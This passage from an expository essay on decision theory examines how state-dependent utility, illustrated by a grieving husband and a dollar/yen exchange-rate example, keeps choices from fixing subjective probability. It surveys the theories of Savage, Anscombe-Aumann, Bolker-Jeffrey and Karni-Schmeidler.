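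The devastated husband is the limiting case of the downhearted one. If his wife's true probability of survival is one half, the inferred probability is 2/3 when *k* is ½, about 0.91 when *k* is 0.1 and about 0.99 when *k* is 0.01. Her death becomes a null event only when *k* reaches zero, but the inferred probabilities are wrong for any *k* other than 1. An observer therefore cannot rely on choices even for the relative probabilities of events that are not null.

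### Dollars and yen

*State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, gives an example in which the difficulty also arises from something as ordinary as a change in the value of money. An observer therefore cannot escape it just by avoiding bets with people about events that change their lives, such as bereavement.

There are three possible states, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent is indifferent between three bets, each paying $1 in a different state. Within each state he cares only about the expected amount of money.

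If an observer takes the dollar as the constant outcome, the three bets offer the same prize. Since the agent is indifferent between them, the observer must assign each rate a probability of 1/3.

Now suppose that another observer takes the yen as constant. She watches the same agent and the same bets, but to her the prizes are 100 yen if the rate is 100, 125 yen if it is 125, and 150 yen if it is 150. For the agent to be indifferent, his probabilities *q* must satisfy

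100·*q*₁ = 125·*q*₂ = 150·*q*₃

The probabilities are therefore in the proportions 1/100 to 1/125 to 1/150. Making them add up to 1 gives 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

The agent satisfies all of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms under both descriptions. He ranks acts by a weighted sum of expected amounts of money, so he meets the standard axioms for choice among lotteries. The remaining axiom requires him to rank lotteries the same way in every state. At any given exchange rate, the lottery with more expected dollars also has more expected yen, so he ranks dollar lotteries the same way at all three rates, and he does the same with yen lotteries. Each observer can therefore apply the theorem correctly and obtain a "unique" probability.

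The two pairs of probability and utility also agree about every act. Here are three.

| Act | Expected dollars (probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Expected yen (probabilities 0.4054, 0.3243, 0.2703) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 at any rate | 1 | 121.62 |
| ¥120 at any rate | 0.987 | 120 |
| ¥300 if the rate is 150, otherwise nothing | 0.667 | 81.08 |

Each number in the last column is 121.62 times the one beside it. The same ratio holds for any other act, so the two rankings are identical. This is the rescaling from the previous section, with the exchange rates as scale factors.

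One might think that the agent's dealings in currency would show which observer is right. They can ask how many yen for certain he would accept today in exchange for a dollar for certain. The first observer reasons that a yen will be worth 1/100, 1/125 or 1/150 of a dollar with equal probability, which averages 0.00822 dollars, so a dollar is worth 1/0.00822 = 121.62 yen. The second averages the three rates with her own probabilities and gets

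0.4054 × 100 + 0.3243 × 125 + 0.2703 × 150 = 121.62

So both observers predict the same marginal exchange rate, but they disagree about what the agent believes. The first would say that he expects an average rate of 125 yen and gives the strongest yen a 33 per cent chance, while the second would say 121.62 yen and 41 per cent.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane conclude that the probability is unique only relative to what one counts as a constant outcome. A fixed sum of dollars and a fixed sum of yen cannot both keep their value when the exchange rate changes, so constant money cannot serve as the normal condition here, as it might in the husband's case, with grief as the exception. At least one sum must vary in value from state to state, and probably both do for someone who buys goods from both countries. Taking a bundle of one dollar and 125 yen as the constant outcome would give a third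 set of probabilities, roughly 0.370, 0.329 and 0.301. Savage had found a puzzle when he described one decision problem at two levels of detail, and the three authors trace it to the same source.

In practice, an observer would probably choose the currency in which the agent earns and spends. That is sensible, but it relies on knowing where he lives and what he buys, which the axioms don't cover.

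### Betting odds and neutral events

De Finetti's method has the same problem, because he defined a probability as a price, and a price must be in some currency. Our agent will pay up to 1/3 of a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if the rate is 100, and up to 0.4054 yen for a ticket worth one yen in the same event. De Finetti showed that a person whose prices break the rules of probability can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But the agent's prices add up to 1 in dollars and also in yen. A bookmaker who trades with him in both currencies at once can't guarantee a profit either, because the agent regards each trade as exactly fair by the same ranking of acts, and he would not regard a package that was certain to lose as fair. Avoiding a Dutch book therefore gives him no reason to prefer one set of probabilities to the other.

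De Finetti's assumption that the bettor is risk-neutral doesn't exclude these cases, because the agent is risk-neutral at every exchange rate and the downhearted husband is risk-neutral whether or not his wife lives. Keeping the stakes small, a common remedy for risk aversion, doesn't help either, because a cent loses half its worth to the husband if his wife dies, just as a dollar does. His highest price for a ticket that pays a dollar if she lives is again two thirds of a dollar. At that price he gains 1/3 of a dollar if she lives and loses 2/3 of a dollar if she dies, when a dollar is worth half as much to him.

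Baccelli warns that practical techniques for eliciting beliefs rest on the same foundations. One is the scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to how close his stated probability comes to what happens. Suppose the husband reports a probability *r* for survival and pays a penalty of (1 − *r*)² dollars if his wife lives and *r*² dollars if she dies. A man who valued money equally in both cases would do best by reporting his true probability. The husband minimises ½·(1 − *r*)² + ½·½·*r*², so he reports *r* = 2/3.

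Giving up expected utility does not remove the difficulty. Economists have built alternatives for people who dislike bets with unknown odds or who weigh known probabilities unevenly. Baccelli points out that most of these keep Savage's third and fourth postulates in some form, so they exclude the cautious and ascetic husbands and cannot detect the other two.

The currency example also undermines Ramsey's test for an event of probability one half, because an agent may be equally willing to bet either way with one set of prizes and not with another. Suppose the agent learns that the rate will not be 125. He is indifferent between a bet that pays $90 if the rate is 100 and $30 if it is 150, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. By Ramsey's test the two rates are equally likely. But if the prizes are ¥9,000 and ¥3,000, he wants the larger one when the rate is 100. That bet is worth $90 or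 $20, an average of $55, while the reverse is worth $30 or $60, an average of $45. Measured in yen, the probability of the lower rate is 0.6.

Ramsey also required the event to be ethically neutral. If that means that every prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event occurs, the test is sound, but the agent's willingness to swap the prizes cannot establish that the event is neutral, as the first section explained. Baccelli presents this difficulty as a dilemma for Ramsey's followers. If the same outcome can occur in different states, its worth may vary between them and the method may mislead. If each outcome can occur in only one state, the theory cannot express whether an outcome's worth varies between states, so it leaves that question unanswered.

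## Writing the state into the outcome

Many people would say that the observer has described the husband's prizes badly. He wants $100 with his wife alive, which is a different outcome from $100 as a widower. If we write the state into the outcome in this way, no outcome changes in value from one state to another, and the difficulty seems to disappear.

### The picnic

Savage gave this reply himself, in his example of a picnicker choosing between buying a bathing suit and buying a tennis racquet. If the outcomes are owning a suit and owning a racquet, the better one depends on whether the picnic is near water or near a tennis court, and the third postulate fails as it did with the fur coat. Savage denied that these possessions are the outcomes and preferred descriptions, quoted by Gaifman and Liu, such as "a refreshing swim with friends" and sitting on a shadeless beach "twiddling a brand-new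 tennis racquet" while the friends swim. According to Baccelli, he answered Aumann's letter in the same way.

The reply seems to work for the husband. Suppose his wife's survival adds 1,000 units of utility to whatever his money is worth to him. Then "$100 and she lives" has utility 1,100, and "$0 and she has died" has utility 0. The observer offers a bet with these two outcomes as prizes, and then the same bet with the prizes swapped. The last column gives the values under the mistaken description from earlier sections, which uses a two-thirds chance of survival and utilities rescaled to fit his bets on money.

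| Act | If she lives | If she dies | True description (probability ½) | Mistaken description (probability ⅔) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on survival | $100 and she lives | $0 and she has died | 550 | 550 |
| Prizes swapped | $0 and she has died | $100 and she lives | 550 | 275 |

The husband is indifferent between the two acts, so the observer correctly infers a probability of one half. A man who matched the mistaken description would prefer the first act. The swapped bet therefore distinguishes two descriptions that no ordinary bet could.

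### Acts that nobody could offer

But the swapped bet would give the husband a living wife if she dies and a dead wife if she lives. Savage's theorem needs such acts because it assumes that every outcome is available in every state. Two states and prizes of $0 and $100 give four of the new outcomes and sixteen acts, of which only four are possible. With three states, as in the currency example of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, only one act in 27 is possible. The others include an act that pays "$1 when a dollar buys 100 yen" when a dollar buys 150. In the picnic example, Gaifman and Liu note, the friend would have to enjoy a refreshing swim while sitting on the shadeless beach with her racquet.

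The four possible acts are the original bets with longer descriptions. If the observer considers only these four, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 still fits the husband's choices, by the same algebra as before. All the new evidence comes from the twelve impossible acts.

Baccelli also objects that the new descriptions rule out state-dependent utility by definition. A fur coat in a frost and a fur coat in a heat wave become different outcomes, so preferring the coat in the frost and a short-sleeved shirt in the heat wave no longer violates any postulate. But Savage presented his third and fourth postulates as conditions that a person's preferences might fail to meet. With these descriptions, economists who assume that money is worth less to a sick man could not state their assumption. Baccelli does not object to pairs of state and outcome themselves, since an agent can rank lotteries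 over them without considering anything self-contradictory.

Another way to make outcomes available in every state is to replace each one with a sum of money that the agent values equally. Gaifman and Liu reject this because it gives up the main attraction of Savage's system, that it applies to outcomes other than money. They also find it unclear what it would mean for a sum to be equivalent to a six-egg omelet when the cook still has an omelet to finish. For the husband, the remedy would be circular, because the value of money itself varies from state to state.

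Gaifman and Liu's own solution is to use fewer constant outcomes. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn had pointed out in 1970 that the outcomes possible in one state may have nothing in common with those possible in another, and he knew of no axiom system that allowed for this. Gaifman and Liu prove that a problem with finitely many events, acts and outcomes needs only two constant outcomes. They use Savage's method, with those two outcomes as prizes, to measure any act ranked between them, so nobody has to imagine a good six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. This removes most of the impossible acts, but the two remaining outcomes must still be worth the same in every state. If the observer picks $100 and $0 for the husband, the answer is again two thirds.

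### Whether imagining is enough

A defender of Savage could say that the husband only has to rank these acts, not be able to perform them, and that people often have preferences about impossible things. Many widowers could say whether they would give up their savings to have their wives back.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, agrees that a person must "imagine herself being offered such impossible gambles", but he mentions it as a drawback. His example is a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss cannot determine the weather, so anyone who ranks this gamble must suppose that causes work differently from how she believes they do.

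The husband's case is harder than the coin. One can describe without contradiction a world in which coins control the weather. But "she lives" contradicts the state in which she dies, unless it means that she dies and then comes back to life. The husband could perhaps imagine that, but he might not value it the same as a successful operation. The observer would again be assuming that an outcome is worth the same in both states, this time with no way to check.

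Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, raises a more general objection. Theorems like Savage's require an agent to rank far more things than anyone has ever ranked. Theorists can often excuse this by asking only that a rational person be able to extend their actual preferences to a complete ranking without inconsistency. Joyce argues that this excuse does not cover acts that a reasonable agent might regard as impossible. He makes the same complaint about a later theory of Fishburn's, which does without constant acts but assumes that, for any two events, there is some act the agent would rather perform given the first than given the second. Joyce says there is no act a person would rather perform with an asteroid about to destroy all life than at the start of a thousand years of peace.

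The defence gives a possible meaning to the claim that the husband's probability is one half. But it is much less useful to an observer who wants evidence of what he believes, because the husband would have to report his feelings about miracles, and none of his choices could confirm the report.

### Ranking propositions

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who thought it "unreasonable to ask a decision maker to express preferences" about things they feel cannot occur. Bolker supplied the mathematics for a theory that avoids asking for such preferences, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

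Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Each proposition has a probability *P* and a desirability *V*. "She lives and I win $100" and "she dies and I win $100" are different propositions, so we don't have to assume that $100 is worth the same in both cases.

The theory has no outcomes whose value is independent of what the agent believes. Broome explains why with Savage's swim. A swimmer may get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may drown, so how much someone wants to swim depends on how likely he thinks these things are. Bolker assumed that one can always divide a proposition further in this way. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, the desirability of "*A* or *B*" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability:

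*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)·*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)·*V*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)]

This lets an observer compare probabilities without offering a bet. Take two incompatible propositions *A* and *B* that the agent finds equally desirable, and a third, *C*, that is incompatible with both and less desirable. If "*A* or *C*" is as desirable as "*B* or *C*", then *A* and *B* are equally probable. For example, let *A* and *B* have desirability 10, and let *C* have desirability 0 and probability 0.2. If *A* has probability 0.2 and *B* has probability 0.6, then "*A* or *C*" has desirability 5 and "*B* or *C*" has desirability 7.5. One of Bolker's axioms, which he called impartiality, requires this test to give the same result whichever *C* the observer uses. This axiom plays the same role as Savage's fourth postulate.

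Jeffrey's theory can also distinguish the two surgeons from the previous section, who bet alike although one was certain that his wife would live and the other would care about nothing if she died. Bolker's averaging axiom requires "*A* or *B*" to rank strictly between *A* and *B* whenever one is better than the other, so every proposition in the ranking has a positive probability. Bolker would therefore leave the wife's death out of the first surgeon's ranking. The second surgeon would rank "she lives or she dies" below "she lives" and above "she dies".

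Neither surgeon can choose whether his wife lives, however, so these comparisons are not choices. Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and this can conflict with choice. Broome discusses two self-interested twins who think alike, each of whom must act nicely or nastily. They get 5 each if both act nicely and 1 each if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose a twin thinks there is a 0.9 chance that they will act alike, whichever way she acts. "I act nicely" then has desirability 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But whatever the other twin does, she gets more by acting nastily, and most people think that a self-interested twin should do so. Broome therefore recommends Jeffrey's theory as an account of what is good for a person, whatever its faults as an account of what she should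 do. If the twin acts nastily, an observer would be wrong to infer that she would have welcomed the news that she was going to.

### What the ranking leaves open

Bolker proved that any ranking of propositions that satisfies his axioms has a probability and a desirability that fit it. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, also restates his theorem about how far the two are unique. In the form Broome gives, a second pair *P*′ and *V*′ fits the same ranking exactly when there are four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that, for every proposition *A*,

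*P*′(*A*) = *P*(*A*)·(*c*·*V*(*A*) + *d*)

*V*′(*A*) = (*a*·*V*(*A*) + *b*) / (*c*·*V*(*A*) + *d*)

The four numbers must meet three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* > 0, so that a more desirable proposition under *V* is also more desirable under *V*′.
- *c*·*V*(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a proposition that must be true, such as "she lives or she dies". This gives *T* a probability of 1 under *P*′.
- *c*·*V*(*A*) + *d* > 0 for every proposition *A* in the ranking, so that every new probability is positive.

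The new pair still obeys the averaging rule, which requires only that *P*′ and *P*′·*V*′ add up when we join incompatible propositions. Multiplying the two equations gives *P*′·*V*′ = *a*·*P*·*V* + *b*·*P*. Both *P* and *P*·*V* add up in this way, so *P*′ and *P*′·*V*′ do too.

Suppose the husband thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, and that "she lives" has desirability 1 and "she dies" has −1. Let *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = ½ and *d* = 1. Then *ad* − *bc* = 1 and *T* has desirability 0, so both conditions hold. The factor *c*·*V* + *d* is 3/2 for "she lives" and 1/2 for "she dies", so their probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4, and their desirabilities become 2/3 and −2. The table also includes propositions about money, assuming he is equally likely to have $100 or nothing whether she lives or dies.

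| Proposition | *P* | *V* | *P*′ | *V*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lives and he has $100 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| She lives | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| She lives and he has nothing | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| He has $100 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| He has nothing | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.22 |
| She dies and he has $100 | 0.25 | −0.8 | 0.15 | −1.33 |
| She dies | 0.50 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
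| She dies and he has nothing | 0.25 | −1.2 | 0.10 | −3 |

Both pairs put the eight propositions in the same order. Under the first pair, having $100 rather than nothing adds 0.4 whether she lives or dies. Under the second, it adds 0.18 if she lives and 1.67 if she dies. So even a complete ranking of propositions does not show whether the husband would value money more as a widower.

The observer's test for equal probability cannot distinguish *P* from *P*′. It only compares equally desirable propositions, and the factor that turns *P* into *P*′ depends only on a proposition's desirability, so the test gives the same result under either. The test does not apply to "she lives" and "she dies", because they are not equally desirable.

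The ranking does narrow the possibilities more than bets do. If we give *T* a desirability of 0, then *b* must be 0 and *d* must be 1, so the new probability is *P*·(1 + *c*·*V*) and only *c* can vary. If the husband's best and worst propositions are those in the table, *c* must lie between −5/6 and 5/6, and his wife's chance of survival between 1/12 and 11/12. If some propositions had desirabilities as extreme as 100 and −100, her chance of survival would have to lie between 0.495 and 0.505.

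The probability is unique when desirability has no upper or lower limit. If *c* were positive, some sufficiently bad proposition would get a negative probability, and if *c* were negative, some sufficiently good one would. So *c* must be 0, *P*′ equals *P*, and only the unit and zero point of desirability can still be chosen freely. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker gives a geometrical version of the result, in which the candidates for the agent's probability lie either along a single line or in a two-dimensional region.

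Most other theories rule out unlimited utilities, because one could use them to build a gamble with infinite expected utility, as in the St Petersburg paradox. Jeffrey's theory allows them because it does not let people attach prizes to any probabilities they like. But it is hard to say which agents have unlimited desirabilities. Broome points out that their ranking must have no best and no worst proposition, but that this is not sufficient, and he finds Jeffrey's exact condition "intuitively opaque". If desirability is unlimited in only one direction, a suitable choice of the four numbers makes it limited in both, so unlimited desirability does not mean that anything is extremely good or bad. An observer therefore has little reason to assume that the husband's desirabilities are unlimited just because that would make his probabilities unique.

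### What would make the probability unique

In Bolker and Jeffrey's result, an agent's preferences only partly determine his probability. They attributed this to starting from a smaller set of preferences than Savage did. Their agent ranks only what he thinks possible, while Savage's also ranks impossible acts, which is enough to fix the probability.

Joyce fills the gap by asking the agent directly which of two propositions is more likely. If the husband says that his wife is as likely to live as to die, then in the table ½·(1 + *c*) must equal ½, so *c* is 0. Joyce proves that if a likelihood ranking and a preference ranking together meet certain conditions, they determine a unique probability and a utility that is unique up to its unit and zero point. He thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire, so he does not regard the extra ranking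 as a concession. This is reasonable if we want to know what it is to be rational. But the husband might say that her chances are even and not act on it, which is why the economists did not simply ask.

The philosopher Richard Bradley instead has the agent also rank conditional prospects, such as "if she lives, I have $100". The agent's degrees of belief are then unique, and his degrees of desire are unique up to the choice of unit and zero point. No such conditional requires the husband to imagine his wife alive in a state in which she has died.

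The table shows how conditionals can help. The value of a prospect such as "$100 if she lives and nothing if she dies" is the average of its values in the two cases, weighted by her chances of living and dying. Under the first pair, this prospect and "nothing if she lives and $100 if she dies" both have a value of 0, so the husband is indifferent. Under the second pair, the first prospect is worth ¾ × 0.75 + ¼ × (−3) = −0.19 and the other is worth ¾ × 0.57 + ¼ × (−1.33) = 0.10, so he would prefer the other. Both prospects are ordinary bets on whether she survives. Neither bets alone nor the ranking of propositions alone settled the probability, but if the husband's desirabilities are the same for bets and propositions, his indifference between these two bets rules out the second pair.

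## Asking for choices between outcomes in given states

An observer can vary the prizes in the husband's bets but not whether his wife lives, and so can't learn from them how he compares money as a married man with money as a widower. The observer could instead ask him directly whether he would rather have $100 with his wife alive or $100 after her death. The husband could also rank gambles in which a device with known odds determines both what he gets and whether she lives. Decision theorists call such a ranking a hypothetical preference.

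Karni and Schmeidler built a theory on these rankings in 1980, and Karni published its main theorem in a book in 1985. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposed a variant that requires less of the agent.

### Lotteries that pick the state

A state-outcome lottery assigns a probability to each pair of a state and an outcome. For example, a wheel might offer a 30 per cent chance that the wife lives and the husband gets $100, a 30 per cent chance that she lives and he gets nothing, and a 40 per cent chance that she dies and he gets $50. Because the odds are given, he can rank the lottery without using his own opinion of her chances. To rank an act, which specifies only what he would get in each case, he has to judge those chances himself. As Baccelli points out, no such lottery is self-contradictory, because each pair combines an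 outcome with a state in which it can occur. Most of the acts that Savage needed for his reply to Aumann combine some outcome with a state in which it cannot occur.

Karni and Schmeidler explain how such lotteries could arise from ordinary decisions. A football fan must decide whether to watch a game in an open stadium or on television, and a forecast gives a 15 per cent chance of rain. Going to the stadium gives him a 15 per cent chance of sitting in the rain and an 85 per cent chance of sitting in good weather. Staying in gives him the same chances of watching television while it rains or the sun shines. The fan can say in advance which he would prefer under that forecast, and he may plan to stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10 per cent.

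Each possible forecast combined with each act gives a state-outcome lottery. The fan must also compare lotteries that come from different forecasts, and these comparisons are much harder to interpret. In the extreme case, he must say whether he would rather be in the stadium when it is certain to rain or at home when it is certain to be sunny.

The agent therefore has two rankings, one of acts and one of state-outcome lotteries. Karni and Schmeidler assume that both satisfy the standard axioms for choice among lotteries. The agent can compare any two options, his comparisons are transitive, and small changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference. The remaining axiom, independence, requires that mixing each of two options, in the same proportion, with the same third option does not change their order.

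Nothing yet connects the two rankings. The consistency axiom does so by turning lotteries into acts. Take a lottery that gives every state a positive probability, and write ℓ(*x*, *s*) for its probability of outcome *x* in state *s* and ℓ(*s*) for its total probability of state *s*. The corresponding act gives outcome *x* in state *s* with probability

ℓ(*x*, *s*) / ℓ(*s*)

This keeps the odds of the outcomes within each state and discards the odds of the states. The wheel above becomes an act that gives an even chance of $100 or nothing if the wife lives, and $50 if she dies. Under the axiom, if two lotteries differ only in what they give in a single non-null state, the agent prefers one to the other exactly when he prefers its act to the other's act.

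The ascetic husband from an earlier section, who would rather have less money if his wife died, satisfies the axiom as long as he has the same preference when he ranks lotteries. The axiom only requires his tastes within each state to be the same when he bets as when he ranks lotteries. It does not restrict how he weighs a gain in one state against a gain in another when he bets, because that depends partly on his beliefs.

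### From two rankings to one probability

The downhearted husband thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and a dollar would be worth half as much to him after her death. Her survival is also worth 1,000 units to him, as in the previous section. The observer first measures his utilities with state-outcome lotteries. She can assign any two numbers to the best and worst prospects, and 22 and 0 make the others whole numbers.

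| What he has | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 22 | 1 |
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |

Let the best prospect have utility 22 and the worst have utility 0. The husband is indifferent between having nothing with his wife alive and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of the best prospect and a 1/11 chance of the worst, so having nothing with his wife alive has utility 20. He is also indifferent between having $100 after her death and a lottery with a 1/22 chance of the best prospect and a 21/22 chance of the worst, so having $100 after her death has utility 1.

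In these units, $100 adds 2 to his utility if she lives and 1 if she dies. In his ordinary bets, $100 also counts twice as much if she lives as if she dies. The difference in utility accounts for that whole ratio, so the observer can infer that he thinks she is as likely to live as to die.

The mistaken description of the husband, in which his wife's chance of survival is two thirds and a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not she survives, implies different answers. A man who fit it would consider $100 after her death as good as a 1 in 11 chance of the best prospect. So one answer about lotteries is enough to tell the two descriptions apart, even though they imply the same choices in every bet about money.

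Karni and Schmeidler prove the general result in the same way.

- The ranking of acts gives a value *w*ₛ(*x*) for each outcome in each state. As in Debreu's theorem, the observer can add a different constant in each state and multiply all the values by one positive number.
- The ranking of state-outcome lotteries gives a utility *u*ₛ(*x*). The observer may change it only by adding one constant and multiplying by one positive number, the same for all states.
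- By the consistency axiom, *w* and *u* represent the same ranking of lotteries within each non-null state. Two such functions can differ only in unit and zero point, so *w*ₛ(*x*) = *c*ₛ·*u*ₛ(*x*) + *d*ₛ for some positive *c*ₛ.
- The constants *d*ₛ do not affect the ranking of acts, so we can drop them. For a null state, we set *c*ₛ to 0.

What remains of the value of an outcome in a state is its utility multiplied by *c*ₛ. To turn these multipliers into probabilities, we only need to make them add up to 1:

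*p*(*s*) = *c*ₛ / (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)

The observer can no longer rescale utilities and adjust probabilities to compensate, because rescaling utility in one state relative to another would change the ranking of state-outcome lotteries.

Karni and Schmeidler's proof that the probability is unique uses an act that trades a gain in one state against a gain in another. Suppose the husband can choose between a chance *r* of $100 if his wife lives and a chance 1 − *r* of $100 if she dies. With the utilities in the table, he is indifferent when *r* is 1/3 if he gives her an even chance of survival, and when *r* is 1/5 if he gives her a two-thirds chance. Any two different probabilities imply different points of indifference for some such trade, so at most one of them fits his choices.

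The method also finds the level constants, since he ranks having nothing with his wife alive far above having $100 without her. It can also test whether utility depends on the state, because an agent whose utility does not can report being indifferent between getting an outcome in one state and getting it in any other.

### States in which nothing matters

One surgeon is certain that his wife will live, and the other would not care about money if his wife died. They place the same bets but rank lotteries differently. The first would rather have $100 than nothing if his wife died, yet he will not pay a cent for a ticket that pays out only if she dies, so he must give her death a probability of 0. The second is indifferent to money after his wife's death both in his bets and in his ranking of lotteries.

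The observer now knows that the second surgeon would not care about money in the event of death, but she still does not know how likely he thinks death is. Any probability from 0 up to, but not including, 1 fits everything he has said and done. In the version that Karni and Schmeidler published in 2016, the probability is therefore unique only once we condition on the states in which the agent prefers some outcomes to others. If the operation had three possible results and the surgeon did not care about money in one of them, we could still find the relative probabilities he assigns to the other two. Baccelli still regards this as major progress, because the observer can now prove that she cannot know the answer, whereas before she could only suspect it.

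### One question about dollars and yen

In the currency example of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, the observer who assumed the dollar had constant value inferred equal probabilities for the three exchange rates, and the one who assumed this of the yen inferred 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703. The observers could ask the agent whether he would rather have a dollar when it buys 100 yen or a dollar when it buys 125. The first observer predicts that he will be indifferent, and the second that he will choose the dollar that buys 125 yen.

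If he does choose it, the first observer is wrong, but the second may be wrong too. They should also ask him how many cents at the rate of 125 are as good to him as a dollar at the rate of 100. If the yen has constant value for him, the answer is 80. If the bundle of one dollar and 125 yen has constant value, it is about 89. Because he is indifferent between bets that pay a dollar at different rates, his answer divided by 100 is the probability of the rate of 125 relative to that of 100. An answer of 80 gives 0.8, which matches the second observer's probabilities (0.3243/0.4054).

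These questions work only if the agent does not care about the exchange rate itself. An exporter might fear one of the rates so much that he would choose the other whatever a dollar was worth to him. To avoid this problem, the observers can use a wheel that gives each of the two rates an even chance. They offer him a choice between a ticket that pays a dollar if the wheel picks 100 and nothing if it picks 125, and a ticket that does the reverse. Both tickets carry the same chance of the feared rate, so his choice depends only on what a dollar is worth to him at each rate. The same precaution matters for the husband, who would choose $100 with his wife alive over $100 without her even if money meant more to him as a widower.

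Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a theorem of this kind, which they described as similar to Karni's 1985 theorem. They imagined an auxiliary experiment that determines both the prize and the state, and they did not need to assume that any outcome is worth the same in every state.

### Supposing the odds

Schmeidler and colleagues used only part of this information. Their agent ranks acts as he actually would, then ranks them again as he would if the states had certain stated probabilities. He never has to compare a lottery that makes his wife's survival likely with one that makes it unlikely. A consistency axiom again requires both rankings to reflect the same tastes within each state.

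Suppose the observer asks the husband how he would bet if his wife's odds of survival were 3 to 1. If he fully accepts the supposition, he will give $100 six times as much weight in these bets if she lives as if she dies. The observer divides six by the stated odds of three and concludes that money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. In his actual bets he gives money twice as much weight if she lives, so the observer correctly infers that he thinks she is as likely to live as to die.

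But the husband may be unable to put his own opinion aside. If he ignores the supposition, his hypothetical bets will be the same as his actual ones. The observer will divide 2 to 1 by 3 to 1 and conclude that a dollar is worth two thirds as much to him if his wife lives as if she dies. From his actual bets, the observer will then infer odds of 3 to 1, which are the odds she told him to suppose. If she had told him to suppose 9 to 1, she would have inferred 9 to 1. His answers satisfy the consistency axiom in both cases because his hypothetical and actual rankings are identical.

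In *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, Karni and Mongin (2000) found that the 1983 version does not guarantee a unique probability, because it depends on an auxiliary probability that the observer chooses arbitrarily. They also showed that the system with a full ranking of state-outcome lotteries does guarantee one.

If the stubborn husband ignores the stated odds, the full ranking would reveal it. He will be indifferent between a wheel that gives his wife a 90 per cent chance of survival and one that gives her a 10 per cent chance, when the money is the same. But he prefers her certain survival to her certain death, so independence requires him to prefer the better odds. The comparisons between different odds, which the 1983 version leaves out, therefore test whether the agent takes the odds at face value.

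Karni and Mongin also considered agents whose choices, like the downhearted husband's, satisfy Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. The two methods may still give different probabilities, and Karni and Mongin argue that the ones from state-outcome lotteries represent what the agent believes. That is right for the husband, if he answers sincerely. Anscombe and Aumann's method gives a probability of two thirds because it assumes something about his attitude to money that he would deny if asked.

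### Choices that nobody faces

Nobody can offer the husband a choice between his wife's survival and her death. Baccelli makes this objection precise by sorting the comparisons according to the odds they involve:

- Two lotteries may both give the wife the chance of survival that the husband actually believes she has. Ranking them is like choosing between two ordinary bets.
- Two lotteries may both give her some other chance, such as 75 per cent. His ranking then says how he would choose if he came to believe that, as he might after a good test result.
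- One lottery may give her a 75 per cent chance and the other 25 per cent. No change in his beliefs would let him choose between these, because he would need to act on both beliefs at once.

The method needs comparisons of the last kind, which include even the simple question of whether he would rather have $100 and a living wife or nothing and a dead one. Baccelli calls these "impossible choices" and contrasts them with Savage's reply to Aumann, which added options that were themselves impossible.

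Karni and Schmeidler granted that it is hard to imagine a real situation in which someone makes such a choice. But they replied that people sometimes change the odds of a state by what they do, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather, and that this behaviour shows these comparisons are conceivable. They added that critics had made the same complaint about Savage's constant acts. Karni and Mongin took up this second reply. According to Baccelli, their discussion is mainly about whether ordinary preferences are immune to the criticisms that economists usually make of hypothetical ones.

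This is a good reply to a follower of Savage, whose theorem needs a ranking of infinitely many acts that nobody will ever offer. It is less convincing as a defence of the method itself. An observer can check how the husband ranks two bets on the operation by offering him both and paying out on the one he takes, but cannot check a preference for "$100 and she lives" in this way, because no observer could keep that promise.

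Baccelli accepts the objection and concludes that an observer needs evidence beyond choices. Observers who claim to rely only on choices need it too, because Savage's assumption that utility does not depend on the state is a claim about prospects the husband can never choose between. An observer using the hypothetical method at least asks him about them. That seems a strong argument for asking, although it does not guarantee that his answer is correct.

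In a second approach, which Fishburn developed in 1973, the agent ranks acts given one event against acts given another. For example, the agent might compare taking a bet knowing that the operation has succeeded with taking a bet knowing that it has failed. Baccelli points out that this also requires the agent to act on conflicting beliefs.

The hypothetical method still draws partly on the husband's bets, which Baccelli counts as an advantage over simply asking him how likely his wife is to live. But its results depend on how accurate his reports are. His bets imply odds of survival equal to twice the worth of a dollar to him if she dies, divided by its worth to him if she lives. If he reports that a dollar would keep half its worth if she died, the odds are even. If he reports 80 per cent, the odds are 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 0.62. If he is ashamed to admit that money would still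 matter to him and reports 25 per cent, the inferred probability falls to one third.

The inference works even if he is wrong about how grief would affect him. If he wrongly expects money to be worth half as much to him, he will rely on that expectation both when he bets and when he answers questions, so the errors will cancel. The inference fails only if the expectation he reports differs from the one that guides his bets.

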